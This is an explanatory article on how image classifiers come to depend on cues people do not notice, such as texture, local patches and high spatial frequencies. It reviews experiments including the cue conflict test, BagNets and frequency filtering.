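# Predictive image features that classifiers use and people do not notice

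## What does it mean for a classifier to use a feature that people do not notice?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "tabby cat" or "airplane". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than written rules. Their answers on ordinary photographs often match people's, but they can rely on quite different properties of the picture. In a well-known example from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a computer to combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin. People see a cat in the resulting image, but ResNet-50, a standard network, gave 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. The same network had given 71.1% to "tabby cat" on the original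 photograph.

Everyone who looks at that picture sees the elephant skin. Classifiers also use properties that even specialists fail to notice, and some that the eye cannot detect. These are separate phenomena, and much of the confusion about them comes from imprecise wording.

### How a network acquires its features

A picture enters a network as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers. The multipliers, called weights, determine the score the network gives each category. The weights start out random, so its first scores are useless. The training program then feeds in labelled images, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It goes through the whole collection many times.

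This procedure can give weight to any property of the images that helps to match the labels. It does not specify ears, outlines or fur. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail is no more natural a clue for a classifier than any other equally predictive property.

Which features help a classifier depends on the image collection, and most of the research uses one of two collections. One is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's makers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had online crowd workers check the labels. The standard version has 1,000 categories. ImageNet's download page lists 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per category, and 50,000 validation images. Many of the categories are finer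 than those in everyday speech. They separate tabby cats from Siamese cats and include many dog breeds, some with nearly the same outline.

The other collection is much smaller. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten categories, including cats, frogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels. A picture of a whole animal at that size can show little detail in its fur, so a finding about fine detail in CIFAR-10 may concern something quite unlike the elephant's skin.

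Most of the findings concern convolutional networks, of which ResNet-50 is one. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small square of pixels, commonly 3 by 3. The same weights apply at every position, so a detector for a slanted edge works anywhere in the picture. The next layer treats the first layer's outputs in the same way. The region of the original image that can affect a unit is its receptive field, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for the width of that region. If the kernel (the small window of weights) in layer l is k_l pixels wide and moves in steps of s_l pixels, the width is

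r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

With three layers of 3-pixel kernels that move one pixel at a time, each output depends on a patch of the image 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels wide. If the first layer moves two pixels at a time, the width becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels.

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that central pixels in a receptive field influence the unit more than pixels at the edge, because they reach it by many more paths. In the 7-pixel example, along a single row, the middle pixel has seven paths to the unit and the outermost pixel has one. As the number of layers n increases, the full receptive field widens in proportion to n, but the part with appreciable influence widens only in proportion to √n. A unit that nominally covers the whole picture may therefore respond mostly to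 a fraction of it, although Luo and colleagues also observed that this fraction grows during training.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, a classifier without this local wiring. The transformer cuts a picture into square patches (a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels) and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, self-attention updates each list with a weighted mixture of the lists from all the patches. The network has to learn from the data which patches lie next to each other. Trained on ImageNet alone, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but it matched or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

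### Cues, features, and where texture ends

People say "feature" both of a tiger's stripes and of something inside a network. Geirhos and colleagues keep the two apart. A cue is a property of the pictured object or of the image, such as its outline, surface pattern or colour. A feature belongs to the network. Ilyas and colleagues define it as a function that turns an image into a number, which is a very permissive definition. How furry a picture is counts as a feature, and so does the brightness of one particular pixel minus that of another, whether or not anyone has a word for it. In their simplest model, with two categories, a classifier multiplies each feature f(x) of the image x by a weight and adds up the results:

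score(x) = b + Σ_f w_f · f(x)

Here b is a constant, and the sign of the score determines the category. The last layer of a deep network does much the same with the numbers the earlier layers compute.

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. Two patches of a photo of fur, for example, have about the same contrast and hair direction, whereas two patches of a photo of a bicycle may show different parts, such as a saddle and some spokes. The researchers define shape as the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its silhouette.

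Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, further divide shape into global shape, the arrangement of the whole object's contours, and local shape, the contours of small parts such as an ear or the rim of a wheel. They separate the two by cutting a picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid scrambles the outline of a cat but leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide, which can still contain a whole ear. A 6 by 6 grid halves the width of the pieces and breaks up many of the small parts too.

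The border between texture and local shape depends on scale. Bottles have no characteristic surface pattern like an animal's fur, so Geirhos and colleagues used a picture of many bottles side by side as the bottle texture. The picture meets the definition of a texture because any large piece of it resembles any other large piece, but a piece the size of one bottle still shows a bottle's contour.

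The psychologist David Navon devised figures that illustrate the same point, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) treat the large letter as shape and the small ones as texture in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, and the two differ only in size. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte described texture as "shape at a fine scale" in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*.

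Two papers with opposite titles can disagree about what "texture" means as well as about how a network behaves. Suppose a network classifies the outline of a bear filled with bottles as "bottle". It has used texture, as Geirhos and colleagues define it. But a unit whose receptive field is one bottle wide may have responded to the ordinary contour of a bottle. Burgert and colleagues reserve "texture" for repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, so much of what the bottles contribute would count as local shape under their definition.

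### Unused, unnoticed and imperceptible cues

"People do not notice it" is just as imprecise. Animal fur is an unused cue, because people see it but do not rely on it to identify an object when the outline suggests something else. They are able to use it, though. Participants in the study by Geirhos and colleagues recognised almost all of the pure texture images, many of which showed only a patch of skin or fur.

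The difference between male and female retinas is an unnoticed cue, one that people could see but do not pick out. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict sex from photographs of the retina. Given a random pair, one from each sex, it ranks them correctly 93% of the time, although clinicians know of no distinct difference to look for. Part of the difference must be visible, since Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that 26 ophthalmologists scored at chance before instruction and much better after it.

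The imperceptible cues, which people cannot detect at all, come from adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter a classifier's answer, and the changed image is an adversarial example. As in training, a program lowers a loss step by step, but it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights, and the loss is for a wrong label. A cap on the total change keeps the result nearly indistinguishable from the original. Adversarial training uses such images to train the classifier so that small perturbations no longer change its answer. For each image, the program searches within the cap for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L the most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. It thus minimises the average of max_δ L(x + δ, y) over images x and labels y, whereas ordinary training minimises the average of L(x, y).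 Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature robust if it still predicts the label under perturbations of this kind, and non-robust if it does not.

Evidence about one of these grades does not carry over to another, because the experiments change different things. The elephant-skinned cat pits one visible cue against another, so it does not test whether the network also responds to patterns that nobody can see. An adversarial perturbation leaves both the fur and the outline looking the same, so a changed answer does not show that the network relies more on fur. The ophthalmologists' progress shows that people can learn, with instruction, to notice a cue they had missed, but it gives no reason to expect the same for a signal too faint for the eye to register.

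The two grades may still be linked. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the preference for texture may be related to the vulnerability to adversarial examples. But the evidence so far gives little reason to hope that one remedy will work for both. Quanta Magazine reports that particular pixel changes could still fool the networks that Geirhos's group had retrained to rely on shape.

The grades also depend on viewing conditions. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, showed each picture for 300 milliseconds. Longer viewing, magnification or higher contrast could reveal a cue that counts as imperceptible under normal conditions.

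### Predicting the label, encoding a feature, depending on it

The statement that a network "uses" a feature may mean that the feature predicts the label, that the network encodes the feature, or that the network's decision depends on it. Researchers test these claims in different ways, and one can be true of a feature when another is false.

A feature predicts the label if the two correlate across the images, and researchers can check this from the data alone. To test whether a network also encodes the feature, they freeze the network's weights, record the activity of one layer for many images, and train a simple linear classifier, called a decoder, to recover the feature from that activity. If the decoder succeeds on new images, the layer carries information about the feature.

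Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made artificial images in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours so that they could control which features predicted the label. In one experiment, shape and colour both predicted it perfectly. After training, a decoder recovered colour almost without error from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, but did considerably worse on shape. In some layers shape was harder to recover than before training, so a network can partly lose a feature during training even when that feature predicts the label perfectly.

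A network can also encode a feature without using it. With Navon's letters, Hermann and Lampinen could decode both the large and the small letter from an untrained AlexNet with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Because that network had not learned any task, successful decoding is weak evidence that a feature affects a classifier's decisions.

Hermann and colleagues extracted more information about shape from the later layers of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet than the network's answers reflected. Those answers followed texture more often than shape. For this reason, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, object to studies that draw conclusions about what a network contains from its final answer alone. The objection is fair, but extracting information from a network with a decoder does not establish that the final answer depends on that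 information.

Showing that a classifier depends on a cue requires changing the cue and checking the output, and the result can depend on how the cue is changed. Suppose a toy classifier separates cats from elephants with the score 2 × surface + 1 × outline, where each feature is +1 for a cat, −1 for an elephant and 0 if the experimenter has removed the cue. An ordinary cat scores 3. A cat with elephant skin scores −2 + 1 = −1, so the classifier answers "elephant", and its answer will match the surface whenever the two cues conflict. If the experimenter removes the surface cue instead, the cat scores 1, the answer is still correct, and accuracy does not fall.

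Burgert and colleagues use a version of this point to challenge the usual interpretation of the elephant-skinned cat. They measure feature reliance, which is how much accuracy falls when they suppress one kind of cue. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after they filtered out roughly half of the fine detail. But suppression has its own limitation, which the toy classifier also shows. A small loss may only mean that the classifier could use another cue instead, and ordinary photographs of cats show both their fur and their outline.

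Both kinds of test also require the experimenter to know which cue to change, and in retinal photographs the cue is hard to identify. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features that networks use to predict sex as elusive, even after researchers have applied heat maps and quantitative analysis. The networks' accuracy on new patients shows that they depend on something predictive in the photographs, but not what it is.

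## How much can a classifier recognise from small patches or fine detail alone?

Researchers can limit what a classifier receives even if they don't know which cue it depends on. Several groups have built classifiers that work from small patches alone, from fine detail alone, or from statistics that omit where things are in the picture. If such a classifier is accurate, the information it received is sufficient for the task, but an ordinary network, which receives the whole picture, may rely on something else. For example, if every cat in a collection has both a cat's fur and a cat's outline, a classifier limited to fur and another limited to outlines could both score 100%, and neither score would measure how much an unrestricted classifier relies on each.

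### Statistics without positions

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a texture by a table of numbers, the Gram matrix, that throws away the layout of the picture. The calculation begins with a layer's feature maps. Each detector in a convolutional layer produces one map, a grid that records how strongly the detector responds at each position. A program takes two maps, multiplies their values at every position and averages the products over all the positions. It does this for every pair of maps, and for each map paired with itself:

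G_ij = (1/M) Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

Here F_ik is the response of detector i at position k, and M is the number of positions. Gatys and colleagues use the plain sum, whereas *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) divides by M as above. For pictures of the same size, dividing by M only rescales the values.

Suppose one detector responds to vertical edges, another responds to orange, and the picture has four positions. The edge map is (2, 0, 2, 0) and the orange map is (1, 0, 3, 0). The products are 2, 0, 6 and 0, so the entry for the pair is 8/4 = 2. The edge map paired with itself gives (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2, and the orange map with itself gives (1 + 0 + 9 + 0)/4 = 2.5. If the positions are shuffled in the same way in both maps, so that the edge map becomes (0, 2, 0, 2) and the orange map (0, 3, 0, 1), all three entries stay the same. If the orange map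 instead changes to (0, 1, 0, 3) while the edge map stays at (2, 0, 2, 0), the entry for the pair drops to 0. The matrix records that edges and orange occur together, but not where.

To find out what these numbers preserve, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the Gram matrices in several layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, matched those of a chosen picture. The result was almost indistinguishable from the original if the picture was a texture. For an ordinary photograph, the process preserved small regions but not their arrangement, and including deeper layers preserved larger regions.

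They then computed the matrices for the ImageNet photographs and used them to train a linear classifier. With the matrix from VGG-19's last pooling layer, the classifier's five highest-scoring categories included the correct one for 87.7% of the validation images (top-5 accuracy). The complete network reached 88.6%, so discarding positions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The experiment leaves open whether classifying ImageNet pictures requires knowledge of an object's overall shape. By the receptive-field formula in the previous section, a unit in VGG-19's last pooling layer nominally covers a region 268 pixels wide, and the pictures were 224 pixels wide. One position in that layer can therefore carry information about the whole object, and averaging over positions does not remove it. Some of VGG-19's detectors also respond only along the borders of the picture, so a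 little information about position remains after averaging.

Gram matrices also don't capture everything that people mean by texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as striped or woven, and had a program group them by the similarity of their Gram matrices. A perfect match with the human categories would yield log₂ 47 ≈ 5.5 bits, but the best result from 12 networks was about 2.7 bits. The program received no labels, so a trained classifier might recover more, but similarity between Gram matrices is a poor measure of how similar textures look to people.

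### Classifying by patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019) avoided the problem of large receptive fields in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. They altered ResNet-50 by replacing many of its 3 by 3 kernels with kernels one pixel wide, which do not enlarge the receptive field. No unit in the resulting network, a BagNet, receives anything from outside a small square patch. The BagNet turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier converts the list into a score for each of the 1,000 categories. The network then averages each category's scores over all the patches:

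score_c(picture) = (1/P) Σ_p score_c(patch p)

P is the number of patches, which overlap. The network chooses the category with the highest average. Since an average does not depend on the order of its terms, the network cannot use how the patches fit together. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five loose wheels would give such a classifier more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of an actual bicycle.

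| Classifier | Width of patch | Share of the picture's area | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 0.2% | about 70% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | whole picture | 100% | 92.9% |

With patches 17 pixels wide, the BagNet is as accurate as AlexNet, the network that started the boom in deep learning for vision in 2012. The best earlier classifiers of this general type, which counted hand-designed local features, had reached about 75% accuracy. The gap between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 may overstate how much larger structure contributes, because the BagNet's narrower kernels may also have made it worse at learning from each patch.

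These classifiers use local shape as well as texture, since a patch 33 pixels wide can hold an eye, a beak or a typewriter key. Brendel and Bethge looked at the highest-scoring patches and found that the BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks and grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. For the tench, a large fish, the best evidence was often fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to photograph themselves holding their catch. The BagNets recognised book jackets by their lettering, so they misclassified a miniskirt photograph containing prominent letters as a book jacket.

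Small patches are also enough to classify many of the much smaller pictures in CIFAR-10. In *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on patches and gave each patch the label of the picture it came from, even if it showed only sky. To classify a picture, they averaged the scores of all its patches. Accuracy was 66.7% with patches of 4 by 4 pixels and 84.2% with patches of 8 by 8, compared with 10% for guessing. An 8 by 8 patch spans a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture and can include an animal's whole head.

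### Do ordinary networks work like BagNets?

Madala and colleagues believe that ordinary networks also classify by patches. Their evidence is that heat maps, which show how strongly each part of a picture supports a category, look nearly identical for networks trained on patches and networks trained on whole pictures. This is weak evidence, because the same regions can support a category in both networks even if only one of them also takes account of how the regions fit together.

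Brendel and Bethge ran more demanding tests. In one, they used the method of Gatys and colleagues to turn photographs into texture-like jumbles, and gave these to VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find the jumbles much harder to recognise than the originals. This test is lenient, because the method builds each jumble to reproduce the Gram matrices of a network's own layers and so preserves the statistics that such a network computes. The method also does not work with ResNets and DenseNets, two families of deeper networks, so the result covers only the older VGG design.

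Another test relies on the way a BagNet adds up evidence from separate patches. If masking a bicycle's front wheel lowers the bicycle score by 2, and masking the saddle lowers it by 1, then masking both must lower it by exactly 3, as long as they are more than a patch's width apart. In a network that responds to the combination of wheel and saddle, the effects need not add up this way. Brendel and Bethge masked a regular grid of squares covering about a quarter of the picture, first one square at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

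The researchers also used the BagNets' heat maps to choose which parts of a picture to hide from other networks. They hid the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the picture. With squares chosen from BagNet-17's map, the average probability of the leading category fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. The best of four common methods that compute a heat map from the tested network itself left 0.16, 0.38 and 0.48. A BagNet's map was a better guide to what mattered in each network than the methods with access to its internals. Because the experiment changed the pictures and measured the output, it shows that ordinary networks depend on many of the same regions as BagNets. The higher probabilities left in the deeper networks fit the masking result, since losing a few parts has less effect on a network that combines distant parts.

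Brendel and Bethge conclude that many networks trained on ImageNet follow a BagNet-like strategy "at least in part". That wording seems right, because the evidence is good for VGG-16 but gets weaker as networks get deeper.

### Scrambled silhouettes and sawtooth edges

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested recognition by shape. They removed almost every cue except an object's contours and counted a network as correct if the right label was among its top five answers. VGG-19 recognised 20 of 40 black silhouettes but only 2 of 40 outline drawings and 2 of 20 glass figurines, all of which people name without trouble. It did worse when the same silhouettes were white on black (7 of 40) or red on white (9 of 40), labelling the red cannon, for example, a fire engine. When the researchers filled the silhouettes with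 the surfaces of other objects, VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40, the surface for 4, and neither for the remaining 31.

VGG-19 could name half of the black silhouettes, so it must get some information from contours. To test whether it was using local or global shape, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that the network recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and altered them in two ways.

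In one version, the researchers cut up each silhouette and rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall form. VGG-19 still recognised five of the six, while ten students recognised 23% after one second and 37% with unlimited time. In the other version, the researchers kept the overall form but gave the contour sawtooth edges. VGG-19 recognised none of these, while another ten students recognised 92% after one second and 97% with unlimited time.

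VGG-19 and people performed very differently, and the network's five correct answers on scrambled objects are direct evidence that it can name a silhouette from its local contours. The experiment is too small to support the paper's broader conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape at all, since it used only six objects, which the researchers had picked because the network recognised them. On average, the network also gave the correct category 2.26 times as much probability when the parts were in their proper places, so their arrangement may have mattered, although the cuts also damaged some local edges.

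The sawtooth result is also weakened by the fact that jagged edges add a new local contour as well as removing the original one. VGG-19 often labelled the jagged figures as curly-haired dogs, such as poodles. A network that made moderate use of global shape might still give the wrong answer if the edge looked enough like curly fur. Both networks in the study, VGG-19 and AlexNet, are also of the older kind that Brendel and Bethge's tests suggest depends most on local features.

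### Splitting a picture into coarse and fine

Limiting a classifier to small patches removes different information from limiting it to fine detail. A patch contains both the coarse shading and the fine detail of one small region. A picture reduced to its fine detail still covers the whole object and often keeps much of the outline.

The Fourier transform is the usual tool for separating an image's coarse structure from its fine detail. It rewrites the image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each pattern has a direction, a strength and a spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles across the image. Low frequencies produce broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies produce sharp edges and fine grain.

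In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) arrange the strengths of the waves on a grid z, with the lowest frequency at the centre, and split the grid at a radius r:

z_low(i, j) = z(i, j) if the distance from (i, j) to the centre is at most r, and 0 otherwise

z_high(i, j) = z(i, j) − z_low(i, j)

Turning each grid back into a picture gives a blurred version and a version with only the detail. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide. With r = 4, the low part contains only waves with cycles at least 8 pixels long, about 5% of all the waves. With r = 12, it contains waves with cycles down to 2.7 pixels long, about 44% of the total, and the blurred picture looks much like the original.

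Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 pictures, split at r = 12, that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the original and from the high-frequency part but wrongly from the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, and the high-frequency part shows almost nothing. These examples prove that such cases exist, but they don't show how common the cases are, because the researchers selected them.

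A more systematic experiment in the same paper seems at first to contradict them. The researchers trained networks on only the low-frequency or high-frequency part of each picture and tested them on complete pictures. Networks trained on the low-frequency part scored between 62% and 77%, depending on r. Those trained on the high-frequency part reached 94% to 99% accuracy during training but scored only 9% to 20% on the test, where guessing gives 10%. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that associations between low frequencies and labels carry over to new pictures much better. However, the high-frequency networks had trained only on faint edges, so the strong, broad areas of light and dark that dominate a complete picture may instead have kept them from using what they had learned.

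*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) removed this mismatch by filtering the training and test pictures in the same way. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, networks that received only high frequencies exceeded 50% accuracy. Networks that received only the lowest frequencies, which left little more than blobs of colour, exceeded 30%. Fine detail therefore contains a great deal of information about the category, and that information carries over to new pictures. Like the BagNets, these networks show which information is enough to recognise many pictures, but not which information a network would use if it had a choice, because they were trained only on filtered pictures.

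### Can people see the high frequencies?

Wang and colleagues base their argument on the assumption (A1) that people perceive only the low-frequency part of a picture, while a convolutional network perceives both the low- and high-frequency parts. If A1 were true, networks that succeed on high-frequency pictures would be using features that no person can see. They support A1 with the eight selected pictures, not with a test of human viewers.

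The claim cannot be right in general, because it depends entirely on r. At r = 4, the high part of a CIFAR-10 picture contains everything with cycles shorter than 8 pixels, including much of what distinguishes an ear or a leg from its surroundings, and anyone would notice if it were removed. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in object detection, where a network must find the objects in a scene as well as name them. Blurring the pictures with r = 128 reduced their detector's score from 35.6% to 27.5%, and they acknowledge that some objects, especially small ones, may have become unclear to people as well. They also found 1,684 pictures in which the detector recognised some objects better after blurring, for no reason that a person could see.

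The high-frequency pictures of Yin and colleagues support A1 better, since the cues in them were nearly invisible. But the researchers made the cues visible by rescaling the pixel values to a standard spread, which raises the contrast. The detail had been too faint to see, not too fine. Viewing distance also affects what people see, so no fixed radius can separate what they see from what they do not. A1 is best read as describing some pictures, at some radii, at their normal contrast.

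### Do ordinary networks depend on particular frequencies?

To measure how much a network depends on certain frequencies, researchers train it on ordinary pictures and test it on pictures with those frequencies removed. In an early example, *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) used CIFAR-10 and a collection of photographed house numbers. They made one copy of each collection without the higher frequencies and another without a random tenth of all frequencies, choosing filters that left the objects easy for a person to recognise. Then they trained networks of 92 and 200 layers on one version and tested them on all three. Accuracy differed by up to 28 percentage points between versions. Networks trained on unfiltered pictures in some cases lost 18 points or more on the low-frequency copies, and the extra layers made little difference.

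Jo and Bengio infer that networks learn surface statistics instead of high-level concepts. Their results are good evidence that networks learn surface statistics, since the filters changed little else, but it is more doubtful that networks learn no high-level concepts. A network that starts near 95%, as theirs usually did on CIFAR-10, and loses 28 points still scores far above the 10% expected from guessing, so much of what it learned must survive the filter. Training on all three versions together closed the gap. Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the networks any concepts, but it means that the sensitivity depends on the training pictures as much as on the network's design.

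Heavier filtering lowers accuracy far more. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 network scored only 18.6% on pictures blurred with r = 5. Another network, trained to be less sensitive to high frequencies, scored 78.3% on the same pictures. The blurred pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify most of the objects, but the standard network had not learned to classify them from that information alone. On ImageNet, a milder filter with r = 37 lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 7%.

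Other researchers look for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a category. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, devised a search fast enough to cover all 1,000 ImageNet categories. For each category, their program tries many random selections of frequencies, keeps the selections that let the network classify the category best, and repeats the search within them. Each of the six rounds keeps 60% of the remaining frequencies, which leaves about 5% at the end (0.6⁶). The researchers then filter new pictures of the category down to that 5% and count how many the network still recognises.

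ResNet-50 recognised more than half of the filtered pictures in 33 categories, and more than 90% in only one. For a compact transformer that also contains convolutional layers, the counts were 142 and 3. Strong shortcuts are therefore rare by this measure. The most extreme example was "window screen", of which ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the complete pictures and 94% of the filtered ones. The network has probably learned a mesh pattern, and the rest of the picture interferes with recognition. However, a filter that left a mesh-like pattern in every picture could produce the same result, because the measure counts only pictures of the category in question.

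Most of the shortcuts corresponded to visible textures. The networks did better on the affected categories than on others when the test pictures had their textures intact, but worse when the pictures were paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio caution that a network with a strong shortcut may still use other information. The compact transformer had the most shortcuts, yet it was more robust to corrupted pictures than ResNet-50, although the two were about equally accurate on ordinary ones.

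More recent general-purpose networks also encode spatial frequencies. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) examined CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. They trained linear decoders to predict how much of a picture's energy lies in each of 12 frequency bands. For both kinds of network, the decoders worked best on the middle layers and less well on the final output. Kitessa and Zhao did not test whether this information affects what the networks do.

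Networks can neglect useful fine detail even in pictures that contain little else. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained networks to classify tissue samples, fabrics, types of ground and other subjects with no distinctive outline. They removed one narrow band of frequencies at a time from the test pictures and measured the loss of accuracy. The networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest bands, which carry shading and camera effects, among other things. When the researchers removed those bands from both the training and the test pictures, accuracy rose by as much as 10%. The fine detail was more useful for classification, but the networks had made little use of it while something simpler was available. Relying on the lowest bands also made them vulnerable to artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies and reduced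 accuracy by as much as 70%.

For CIFAR-10, Şirin and colleagues found that reliance was spread more evenly across frequencies, though most of the accuracy still came from the lower ones. This can be reconciled with the standard network's score of 18.6% on blurred pictures, because the two experiments remove very different amounts. Blurring with r = 5 removes about 92% of the waves at once, while Şirin and colleagues removed only one band at a time. Each high band may matter little by itself even if a network cannot cope with losing them all together.

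## Do classifiers follow texture or shape, and can the tests tell?

A network that receives only small patches or only fine detail has to use them. Geirhos and colleagues instead tested ordinary networks on pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as the elephant-skinned cat, so the networks could use either. People classified these pictures by shape, but the networks used texture. This cue conflict experiment became the standard way to measure whether a classifier follows shape or texture. Later researchers found that the networks' scores depend heavily on the choice of pictures and the scoring method, and some reached the opposite conclusion with other tests.

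### The cue conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on images with some cues removed. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings. But the networks were trained on photographs, not line drawings, so they may fail on drawings because the whole picture is unfamiliar, whatever they rely on in photographs. Cue conflict images, in which the cues point to different objects, reduce this problem because they look more like photographs.

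The experiment covered 16 categories: five kinds of animal (such as cats and elephants), five kinds of vehicle (such as cars and boats) and six kinds of household object (such as bottles and clocks). The researchers collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and 48 texture images, three per category. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and replaced any source image that at least one of them misclassified. So any network that missed the cat in a mixed picture had recognised the same cat in the original photograph.

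Style transfer then combined the images. A program adjusts a picture's pixels step by step to meet two targets. The first is to match the Gram matrices of the texture image, which adds the elephant's skin texture. As the previous section explained, these matrices record which detectors respond together but not where. The second is to match the network's responses to the object photograph, position by position, in a deeper layer. This keeps the cat's contours in place.

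The researchers made five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture category, or 1,280 in all. They left out of the analysis the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category, so 1,200 pictures with conflicting shape and texture remained.

Ten people classified the pictures. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds (the paper's appendix gives 200), followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise cuts short the brain's further processing of the picture, making the comparison fairer with networks that pass each picture through their layers only once. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture.

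Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Suppose a network gives the shape category for 170 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture category for 620, and another category for the remaining 410. Its shape bias is 170 / (170 + 620) = 21.5%. The formula leaves out the 410 other answers, about a third of the total.

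People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Deeper, wider and more compact networks also had a texture bias, as did a network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the experiment with different instructions. Ten people told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the first group had. Ten others, told to ignore the shape and click on the texture category, still chose the shape much of the time. People evidently find it hard to suppress their preference for shape, at least when they see a picture so briefly.

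### How later networks score

Most later networks still score well below people. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report that neural networks typically score 20% to 40%, compared with 96% for adults and 88% for children aged four to six. They tested convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks trained without labels, and vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. The highest scores came from networks they trained themselves, using pictures that started out blurred, faint and colourless, like a newborn's view, and gradually became sharper. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 90% to 94%, depending on the image collection.

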